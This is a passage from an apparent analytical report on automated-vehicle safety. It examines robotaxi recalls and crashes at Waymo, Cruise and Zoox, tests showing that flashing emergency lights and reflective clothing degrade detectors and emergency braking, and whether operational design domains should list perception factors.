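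Collisions with chains and gates went on for longer. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven of them, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo later told the agency about nine more, the last in December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to the way the system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection", which covers nearly everything the software does. The 16 collisions may not have had a single cause, since a chain across a driveway is thin and easy to miss, while a gate is large.

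Both companies own their cars and can update them remotely, and they had finished all four repairs before they filed the recalls. The last column gives the closest entry in PAS 1883.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | Fix | Closest entry in PAS 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus | April 3, 2023 | 300 | Software, March 25, 2023 | Type of traffic agent |
| Waymo, towed pickup | February 16, 2024 | 444 | Software, by January 12, 2024 | Type of traffic agent |
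| Waymo, utility pole | June 10, 2024 | 672 | Software and map, by June 6, 2024 | Street furniture |
| Waymo, chains and gates | May 12, 2025 | 1,212 | Software, by December 26, 2024 | Automatic access control |

None of these entries would have identified the danger. A city taxi's ODD has to include buses, pickups and poles, and PAS 1883 has no entry for a bus whose rear hides its front or a pickup facing the wrong way. The most useful entry, automatic access control, would cover a car-park barrier but not a chain between two posts, though a taxi could avoid car parks without losing many trips. A ban on alleys would have prevented the pole crash with little loss of service, but nobody had an obvious reason to write one before the crash. All four cases get the fourth answer on the test used here, because no attribute describes what went wrong.

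### San Francisco, October 2, 2023

Cruise's most serious crash is also the best documented. The company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to report on Cruise's dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to report on the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's redacted.

At 9:29 p.m., a Cruise taxi without passengers and a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left pulled away from a traffic light at the same time. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

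The table combines Exponent's timeline with the one in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman's analysis of both reports. Times are in seconds relative to the Cruise car's impact with the pedestrian.

| Time | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | About 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
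| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.3 | – | Software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | Car hits her |
| 0.23 | – | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Car stops |
| 1.83 | – | Car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | Car stops for good, about 20 feet farther on |

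### How the software lost her

The Cruise car's system had tracked the woman for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her, and had labelled her correctly. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the system's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software compared those paths only with the car's own route and did not compare them with each other, and the car kept accelerating.

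Within a second of the Nissan's impact, as the pedestrian tumbled over its hood and roof, the Cruise car began tracking her only intermittently. It eventually braked because it detected something in the space ahead, not because it was tracking a pedestrian. When choosing how to respond after a collision, Cruise's software treated every non-vehicle object as a person, so Exponent concluded that the unstable label did not contribute to the dragging. Cruise's rule for unidentified objects was much safer than Uber's.

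The collision software's more serious error was to place her beside the car and record a side impact. Just before the impact, the lidars it relied on could detect only one of her legs, raised and bent towards the next lane. The software was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas it would have made an emergency stop after a frontal one.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed there even after misjudging the impact. However, the map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the spot as a stopping place. The car apparently moved only because both errors occurred.

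A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The system briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped only because her body's resistance made its wheels turn at different speeds, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Pulling over is a common fallback manoeuvre, but in this crash it caused further injury. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff after hitting something that might have been a person. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

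### Whether the car could have avoided her

Exponent's figures suggest that the Cruise car could have avoided the first impact if it had reacted when the Nissan hit the woman, although Exponent concluded that the impact "may not have been avoidable" even then. It calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that, when the Cruise car was about 23 metres from the point of impact. From there, the car could have stopped in time with gentle braking of less than 2 m/s², even after a half-second delay. Exponent may have had reasons for its conclusion that the redacted report does not show.

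Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. On those assumptions, a driver who reacted to the Nissan's collision within about 2.3 seconds would have stopped short of her. Reacting and braking would have taken longer than the 2.9 seconds available, but a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. Exponent's conclusion therefore holds for most of the reaction times it assumed, but not the fastest. Developers usually promise that automated cars will react faster than people.

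Koopman's criticism begins with what the Cruise car did earlier, while the woman was crossing its lane. The car more than doubled its speed because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. He also objects that Exponent keeps switching its standard of comparison between a highly capable robot and an ordinary human.

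The ODD attributes closest to this crash are pedestrians and darkness. A taxi service in San Francisco cannot exclude pedestrians from its ODD, and neither report treats darkness as a cause. The car never exceeded 19.1 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit. No attribute covers a person thrown into the lane by another vehicle or a person lying under the car, so this crash also gets the fourth answer.

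### What Cruise disclosed

By the morning of October 3, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, but Cruise left the dragging out of the Standing General Order reports it sent to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. In meetings with officials on October 3, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a video that included the dragging. They did not point it out, and internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

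Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. It interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied and could not guarantee their accuracy. Koopman sensibly recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, although some of the most damaging facts about the crash come from these reports.

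The recall filing is less informative. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated November 2 and covering 950 vehicles, Cruise attributed the dragging to collision-detection software that could make a car pull over after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise said its software update would have kept the car stationary. It did not mention the map error or the failure to anticipate that the woman might end up in the car's lane, both of which Exponent listed as contributing factors about six weeks later. Cruise also wrote that the car "braked aggressively but still made contact". That is true of the whole sequence, but the car had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her.

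Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance was about 40% if the true rate was one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it was one per 100 million. One crash is not enough to determine the rate, but it makes the lower rates in Cruise's range look less likely.

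NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, a broader question than how they behaved after a collision. When it closed the case in January 2025, it repeated Cruise's explanation of the defect. It counted five collisions with pedestrians, three of them with injuries, and noted that the cars had taken avoiding action each time. Cruise had stopped operating by then, and NHTSA did not publish a finding on whether the cars had been cautious enough.

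### School buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis began driving past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. The cars slowed or stopped correctly, then set off again too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles, attributes the problem to a software release dated August 20 that changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software would sometimes treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to clear the road.

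This was a prediction failure in a car that had recognised the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The nearest attribute in PAS 1883, the presence of special vehicles, would not have revealed the danger, because the fault came with a new software release. Before that release, the same cars could meet the same buses on the same streets without this problem. Cruise's articulated-bus fault also came with a software release, about ten weeks before the crash. An ODD description can therefore remain accurate about the road while software updates change the car's weaknesses.

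Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software to resolve the problem. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Software can easily enforce such an ODD limit on place and time, but the limit would not cover school bus stops on residential streets far from any school.

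A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair. The company's explanation may be correct for the first incidents but incomplete. Outsiders could not check it when Waymo filed the recall, and the later incidents are the best test of it so far.

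### Flood water and smoke

ODD descriptions do cover flooding, as the Capri trial's did. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo states in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on May 6 for 3,791 vehicles, that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for such water. The company does not explain why. Perhaps the software weighed the flood against the danger of stopping in fast traffic.

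Waymo responded the same day by narrowing what it calls the "approved scope of operation", using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The filing is rare public evidence of a company using its ODD as a safety measure. The method works because a company can act on a forecast and a map before the car sets off, without relying on the car to recognise anything. NHTSA still asked Waymo for an amended report describing the final remedy, which was under development.

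Under the test used here, flooding does not fit neatly into any of the four answers. A standard attribute could have excluded the event, probably without excluding much ordinary driving. Waymo wrote that it had excluded "additional" conditions, so some limits already existed, but it did not say whether the flooded road fell outside them.

Smoke is also a standard attribute in operating-domain descriptions. On June 20, 2026, an empty taxi from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene that had no cones around it. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed on July 8 for 105 vehicles, describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox found no other event of this kind. It released a software update a week later.

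Even a precise smoke limit would have done little for this car during the drive, because its software might not have detected that it was in smoke. A weather forecast would not have shown the fire either. As an interim measure, Zoox strengthened its existing procedures for keeping cars away from active fires. Those procedures can work only if the company learns of a fire before its cars get there.

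### Closed freeway lanes

PAS 1883 also includes roadworks, and highway agencies plan many of them well in advance. Even so, on April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymo taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars dealt with closures. On May 18, seven more taxis drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on June 17 for 3,871 vehicles, the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

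The two reasons require different fixes, and the wording doesn't specify which applied to which car. Waymo addressed both in a software update that it finished installing on June 29. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company also changed its procedures to identify planned roadworks better. This change comes closest to an enforceable ODD limit, because a map can exclude a scheduled closure even if the car would miss the signs, though not a closure that starts early or that nobody has reported.

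In November 2026, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Days earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's taxis from freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department said three taxis had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. It called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes.

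Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871 vehicles, a figure that matches the June recall and may have been carried over from it. In late November, Waymo had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. That limit is easy to enforce and prevents these entries completely, but it also rules out all ordinary freeway trips.

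## Controlled tests of flashing lights and reflective clothing

A crash report or recall filing can show that a system failed in a particular scene, but most scenes contain several possible causes. A fire truck blocking a freeway lane at night is stationary, poorly lit, unusually shaped and covered in flashing lights. To find out which of these matters, a test has to change one and keep the rest the same, much as NHTSA did after Williston when it compared crossing vehicles with vehicles ahead. Researchers have run such tests on emergency lights and reflective clothing. Both are meant to attract drivers' attention, but they can make some camera-based systems worse at detecting the vehicle or person.

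### Confidence that rises and falls with the lights

An object detector is software that marks the objects in an image and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. A car's software normally ignores any object that scores below a threshold chosen by the developer. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured how emergency lights affect these scores in *PaniCar*, a study by Ben-Gurion University, the University of California, Irvine, and Fujitsu.

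The researchers used the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 to film a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, and halfway through they switched on blue and red emergency lights on the Civic's roof. They ran the video through four widely used detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN). While the lights were off, the detectors' confidence scores for identifying the Civic as a car stayed above 0.9. Once the lights were flashing, the scores fluctuated, and in at least three of the detectors they sometimes fell below 0.4. In two frames from another Tesla recording, SSD's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

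The effect also appeared in video from a second Level 2 car (manufacturer not named in the study), five dashcams and a phone. A light sensor pointed at one set of lights recorded about 1.3 flashes per second, and the detectors' confidence varied at the same rate, which is good evidence that the flashing caused the changes in confidence.

Flashing lights interfered with detection much more in darkness. With a phone camera five metres from a Ford Fiesta, Faster R-CNN's lowest detection score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. Flare from the lights spreads across the image and changes the car's apparent colours, and it is more prominent at night because there is little other light.

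Some lights had little effect on detection. With a blue set, Faster R-CNN still detected the car in about 90% of frames at a strict threshold of 0.9, but with a red and blue set, a fifth of its scores were below 0.4. The flash pattern or the brightness may explain the difference. Colour probably doesn't, because a separate test found large swings with blue, yellow and red lights alike.

Many systems use tracking software to link detections from one frame to the next, which could bridge short gaps. Feldman and colleagues tried three trackers, and none made up for the lost detections.

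### Retraining the detector

Existing software for removing flare did not solve the problem, although it can make a picture look better to a person. Average confidence stayed below 0.6 with all four methods tested, and most were too slow to use in a moving car.

The researchers' own fix, Caracetamol, first passes each image through a filter trained to remove the flashes. A copy of the detector, retrained on night-time pictures with artificial flashes added, then examines the filtered image. The original detector still runs on the unfiltered image so that the car doesn't miss anything it would have detected without the fix.

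On real videos of emergency vehicles, the filter and retraining together raised the average confidence of YOLOv3, an older version of YOLO, from 0.50 to 0.71 and its lowest confidence from 0.18 to 0.59. Faster R-CNN's average rose from 0.63 to 0.81, but retraining alone raised it to 0.80, so the filter added almost nothing. SSD's average rose only from 0.49 to 0.56.

The benefit of retraining depends on the confidence threshold. After retraining, the share of YOLOv3's scores above 0.5 rose from 51% to 100%, but the share above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%. Running the original detector alongside the retrained one should preserve those high-confidence detections. The researchers did not measure how often the retrained detectors reported a vehicle that was not there, an error that can cause false braking.

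### An attribute for the vehicle but not its lights

PAS 1883 has entries for special vehicles and ambient light but none for flashing, so under the test used here the factor gets the fourth answer, that no attribute fits. A developer could still exclude emergency vehicles at night, but the car would have to recognise them just when flashing lights can lower a detector's confidence that a vehicle is present. The car could look for the lights instead, and *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) describes a detector trained to do that. In tests with moving vehicles, it detected the lights more than 91% of the time by day and more than 99% at night, because darkness gives them more contrast. The two studies are compatible, because the brightness of the lights makes the vehicle harder to detect but the lights themselves easier to detect.

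The system's weak point is its range. It could not detect the lights beyond about 60 metres, although its developers expect better results with larger, more powerful lights. A car at 70 mph covers 60 metres in under two seconds, too little time for an orderly handover to a driver. At 30 mph it takes about four and a half seconds, so the method looks more useful in cities than on the highways where Teslas hit emergency vehicles.

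### The same dummy in four outfits

Reflective material on safety clothing sends light back towards its source. At night that source is usually a car's headlights, so the material looks very bright to the driver and to a camera behind the windscreen, while the rest of the person stays dark.

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 models for IIHS. Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph while an adult-sized dummy crossed from either side. The dummy wore black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or white clothes. The researchers tested every outfit with the car's low beams on at three lighting levels: no street lighting, 10 lux at the crosswalk, and the federally recommended 20 lux.

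The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its trials and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 trials. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the average speed reduction with low beams.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
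| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the clearest comparison, at 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed by 84% for the dummy in black but did not slow at all when the same clothes had reflective strips 3 centimetres wide. With the strips, the CR-V's speed reduction fell from 39% to zero. On the unlit road, the CR-V did not react to any outfit, so those runs can't be used to compare clothing.

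Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The 167 trials covered 78 combinations of car, outfit, lighting and direction, or about two trials per combination. Each figure in the table averages two directions. The CR-V's drop from 95% to 62% for white clothing under brighter light is therefore weak evidence that more light made the car perform worse. The zeros for strips are more convincing because they recur in both cars at every light level.

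Reflective strips on a pedestrian's joints help people recognise walking movement. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may instead have detected separate pieces rather than a whole human shape, but they say the cause is unclear. All three cars had at least one forward camera and two also had radar, so at least one of the two cars that missed the dummy with strips had radar. The radar may have detected the dummy, but the system's confidence may have been too low to trigger braking.

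### Proper work clothing, by day and by night

Road workers usually wear strips on bright fluorescent fabric, not on black, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether the fabric matters. The American motoring organisation AAA tested this later the same year. Its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports on four cars approaching a crossing dummy at 25 mph. The dummy was dressed first in ordinary clothes and then in a fluorescent shirt and trousers that met the highest American visibility class for such clothing. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting. Each figure is the number of runs out of five in which the car avoided the dummy.

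| Car | Night, ordinary | Night, high-visibility | Day, ordinary | Day, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

In total, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs with ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothes. The high-visibility clothes may have made the Malibu more likely to avoid the dummy and the Accord less likely, effects that would nearly cancel out in the total.

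The Accord braked in three of its five night runs with ordinary clothes and in none with high-visibility clothes. The sample is small, and even if clothing had no effect, there would be a one in twelve chance that all three braking runs would be ones with ordinary clothes. The result is easier to believe because another Honda, the CR-V, had failed with both kinds of reflective clothing in the IIHS tests. In daylight the Accord stopped for the high-visibility clothes every time, so the clothes alone did not cause the failures, which apparently also required darkness and headlights.

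A German test published in October 2026 supports the same conclusion. The motoring club ADAC tested six cars in the dark, and all of them avoided an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest (Hesse, *ADAC-Studie*, 2026). Problems arose with reflective work clothing and children's clothing, according to the club's press release, *ADAC Studie zeigt gefährliche Sicherheitslücke bei Notbremsassistenten* (2026). Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht* (2026) reports that the systems often recognised the children too late or not at all.

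An ordinary vest covers only the torso, so perhaps reflective material is more disruptive on the arms and legs. This is consistent with the results for the CX-5, which slowed for the jacket but not for the strips, but not with those for the CR-V, which slowed for neither.

### What an ODD could say about clothing

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) strictly has no ODD, so the question is whether a developer could have described the same weakness in the ODD of a driving system. PAS 1883 has no entry for clothing, so the fourth answer applies. Excluding roadworks would keep a car away from many people in reflective work clothes, but not from a police officer at a crash, a jogger or a child walking home from school.

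Darkness, by contrast, is a standard attribute in operating-domain descriptions, and it evidently matters. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, analysed 5,894 trials of 212 vehicles and found that, on average, the systems reacted later and slowed less at night on low beams than by day. IIHS estimates that these systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads. Excluding night driving would therefore address a real weakness, but it would also rule out a great deal of ordinary driving.

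A minimum street-lighting level would rule out less driving, but the bands suggested in PAS 1883 are too coarse to set one. Both 10 and 20 lux fall in the wide band between night and day, yet for the dummy in black, the CX-5 slowed by 31% at 10 lux and 84% at 20 lux. A developer could set its own minimum, such as 20 lux, but the CX-5 would still have failed to respond to the dummy with the reflective strips.

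Changing the tests may do more than changing the ODD. IIHS's standard pedestrian test uses dummies in black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned the test's second-best rating, "advanced", at night. Kidd and Spivey warn that such narrow requirements may encourage narrow designs, and recommend varying the clothing. Manufacturers respond to ratings. After IIHS introduced a tougher test for collisions with vehicles ahead, 22 of the latest 30 models earned one of the top two ratings, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025).

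### From a test to a particular crash

The clothing tests used complete production cars, so they show that those cars can miss a dummy in reflective clothing. They do not show how often this happens on the road, at other speeds or with real people. They also do not show whether reflective clothing makes people less safe overall, since it helps drivers notice them and AEB matters only when the driver has not reacted. Crash data cannot answer this question as long as the federal reporting form has no field for clothing.

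The link between the flashing-light experiments and real crashes is much weaker. Feldman and colleagues began their work because of the 16 crashes that NHTSA had investigated at emergency scenes and roadworks, but they never tested Tesla's own detection software. They used the Tesla only to record video and tested public detectors trained on a general collection of photographs. Tesla's software may perform better or worse. Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, told WIRED, "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles." He was discussing an earlier version of the study that used only the dashcams, in an interview reposted in Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car’s Automated Driving System*.

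Nassi suspected the lights because ambulances, police cars and fire trucks differ in shape and size, so he reasoned that the type of vehicle could not be responsible. But these vehicles were also typically stopped in or near a traffic lane, and radar-based systems have trouble with any stopped vehicle. NHTSA also chose these crashes because they happened at emergency scenes, so flashing lights would be common in that group even if they had no effect on the cars that crashed.

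Another reason for doubt is that, in the crashes for which NHTSA had video, the scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. A light flashing 1.3 times per second completes about ten cycles in that time, and the detectors' confidence recovered between dips. Brief dips alone might delay braking without preventing it. They would do more harm in software that needs several confident detections in a row before it acts, but Tesla has not disclosed whether its software works that way.

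The experiments also covered only short distances. The farthest camera position was 30 metres from the car. A vehicle at 70 mph travels that far in just under a second and needs about 56 metres to stop under full braking, so the detector would have to work from farther away than any position tested.

NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights in certain circumstances, but it did not name a manufacturer. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its program for rewarding people who report security flaws. That reply addresses the part of the study about attackers who might use such lights deliberately, but not ordinary encounters with emergency vehicles, such as an ambulance at a crash scene.

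Tesla could test the explanation by running video from the crashes through the software those cars were running, once as recorded and once with the flashes edited out. If the software detected the parked vehicle much earlier in the edited version, the lights very probably contributed to the crash. Outside researchers cannot do this because neither the footage nor detailed reports on the 16 crashes are public.

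## Whether operating-domain descriptions should name perception factors

A future edition of PAS 1883 could add an entry for reflective clothing, with values such as "vest" and "strips on the limbs". Safety engineers disagree about whether such entries belong in an operational design domain (ODD). Some think the ODD is too coarse for software that learns from example images, and want it to name more of what affects that software. Others want it to describe only the outside world and would put perception factors in a separate hazard analysis. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who reviewed Uber's safety report, is the best-known advocate of the view that no list made in advance will be complete, so developers must keep measuring how the system performs on the road.

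A developer can do all of these at once, but the choice affects who can read about a weakness and whether the car, the engineers or the regulator is supposed to act on it.

### The case for finer entries

Different parts of the software need different descriptions of the same scene. Abrecht and colleagues, the Bosch engineers who call the ODD a relatively high-level semantic description, use a junction as their example. Software that plans a path through it needs information about the lanes, signs, traffic lights and other road users. The colour, texture and lighting of all these things also affect software that interprets camera images. The published attribute lists suit the planning software much better than the image-interpretation software.

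People who work with ODDs have noticed similar gaps. For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 of them for about an hour each. Seven worked for two parts suppliers in Sweden and the United States, four for carmakers in Sweden, China and Japan, one for a Japanese research company and one for the Swedish transport agency. The researchers sorted the answers into themes and kept those that most of a focus group of four interviewees accepted.

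All 13 interviewees agreed with SAE International's definition of an operational design domain (ODD), but most also called it incomplete. The main omission they identified was the state of the vehicle, including what its sensors can do. Ten wanted road and lane conditions to be explicit. The focus group agreed that it was unclear what "good weather conditions" means and that there was no standard way to tell whether an ODD was complete. Interviewees also described assumptions that nobody had recorded as assumptions, and software developers who had no say in the ODD their software had to satisfy.

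This study is small and centred on one supplier, and it collected opinions rather than data on failures. The interviewees complained that there was no common standard. ISO 34503 has since provided a shared vocabulary, but not a way to show that an ODD is complete.

Making the entries finer quickly multiplies the number of combinations. If a standard described each pedestrian by clothing colour, reflective material, posture, carried object, background and street lighting, with five values for each, there would be 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The IIHS study of reflective clothing tested 78. Abrecht and colleagues themselves do not think finer entries can solve the problem, because the possibilities at the pixel level are practically infinite and they consider it practically impossible to identify every relevant property.

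A car also cannot apply an operating-domain limit on pedestrians in dark coats when it fails to detect the pedestrian.

An operational design domain (ODD) can name a perception factor to include it as well as to exclude it. If the ODD lists pedestrians in reflective clothing as permitted, the developer has to show that the car can detect them. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) describes this use of an ODD. If the ODD includes junctions without traffic signals, the system may need to be able to turn across oncoming traffic, which a motorway system may not need to do. Abrecht and colleagues would also use the ODD to plan data collection, and they suggest recording in varied real conditions to capture details nobody thought to specify.

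An entry used this way affects how the car is trained and tested, but the car never has to measure the factor on the road, so the objection about enforcement doesn't apply. However, the entry could go in a test plan just as well, which weakens the case for putting it in the ODD.

### Keeping the description to the outside world

Shakeri defines an operational design domain (ODD) by attributes of the physical surroundings, and accepts that it changes whenever the developer changes the sensors. The sensors determine where a limit lies, such as how many millimetres of rain the car can handle, but the ODD does not list the sensors themselves. The advantage is that a weather service or highway agency can check the limit without knowing anything about the software.

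WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, made a similar distinction in April 2026, when it proposed rewording a passage of UN guidance that had treated new "behaviours" as a matter for the ODD. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), WMG proposed the change because the ODD "does not include a definition of traffic behaviour". By that reasoning, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk would not be an ODD entry either.

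Perception factors would instead go into the hazard analysis of ISO 21448, the standard on hazards from systems that have not malfunctioned. Abrecht and colleagues explain the standard's chain of cause and effect. The table applies that chain to the 2023 crash in which a Cruise taxi ran into an articulated bus, though Cruise did not use these terms in its recall filing.

| Link in the chain | Meaning | The bus crash |
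|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | A weakness in one element of the system | Software assumes that a hidden front section is still moving forward |
| Triggering condition | A condition that activates the weakness | The rear of the bus hides the front while the bus slows down |
| Output insufficiency | What that element gets wrong | Prediction that the rear will keep moving forward |
| Hazardous behaviour | What the vehicle does as a result | The car brakes too late |

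A perception error does not always lead to a crash. In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network misclassifies a kind of stop sign that was missing from its training data. If it classifies the sign as another one that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

ISO 21448 ties a factor to a particular system, which fits the evidence better than a general attribute. In the IIHS tests, the Honda and the Mazda failed to react when the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs, while the Subaru nearly always stopped. The strips are therefore a triggering condition for the first two cars but hardly one for the Subaru. Ünal and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that the "trigger conditions" on their own list are properties of the environment, whereas those in ISO 21448 depend on the system.

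The analysis also helps engineers choose a remedy. A network might miss a stop sign because someone has put a sticker on it to fool the software, or because the sign is an unfamiliar kind. Training the network on more pictures of unfamiliar signs would not necessarily protect against such stickers.

The main drawback is that outsiders can rarely read a company's hazard analysis. Ford drivers, for example, could not learn from the manual about the company's 65 mph rule for stopped vehicles. Defenders of the division can reply that few owners read manuals anyway, and that a regulator can demand to see the analysis. That reply is reasonable where a regulator approves the system before sale, but it is much less useful to a city deciding whether to welcome driverless taxis, or to a driver of a Level 2 car in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

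When the analysis reveals a condition that someone can check in advance, the developer can add it to the ODD, much as Waymo did with flooding on fast roads.

Newer software may make the chain harder to apply. In an end-to-end system, a single AI model does the whole driving task, from interpreting the images to deciding what to do. A paper that Japan submitted to a UN working group in October 2026, summarised on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, lists concerns about such systems, including limited insight into the model's decisions and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. Investigators of the Tempe crash could follow the changing labels because Uber's software had a separate classifier that produced them. An end-to-end model may have no such output to examine.

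### What a car can check while driving

Enforcing an operational design domain (ODD) during a drive requires monitoring its attributes. Sensors cannot always measure an attribute, so the developer has to decide what the car does when a measurement is unavailable.

Treating an unknown value as a breach of the limit is cautious, and it works for rain because the car can stop if its rain sensor fails. The same rule for pedestrians' clothing would stop the car on every empty road, because the car cannot distinguish an empty road from one with a pedestrian it has missed. Treating an unknown value as acceptable would remove the limit in the cases it was meant for. A car therefore cannot enforce a limit that it cannot measure while driving, however precise the limit is.

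Vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, may make more conditions measurable. Ünal and colleagues tested whether these models could act as "ODD sensors" without special training. They collected ten pictures for each of 232 concepts and counted how often four models named the right concept.

| Model | All concepts | Trigger conditions | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 72% | 69% |
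| GPT-4o | 72% | 69% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 65% | 77% |
| Molmo-72B | 45% | 26% | 32% |

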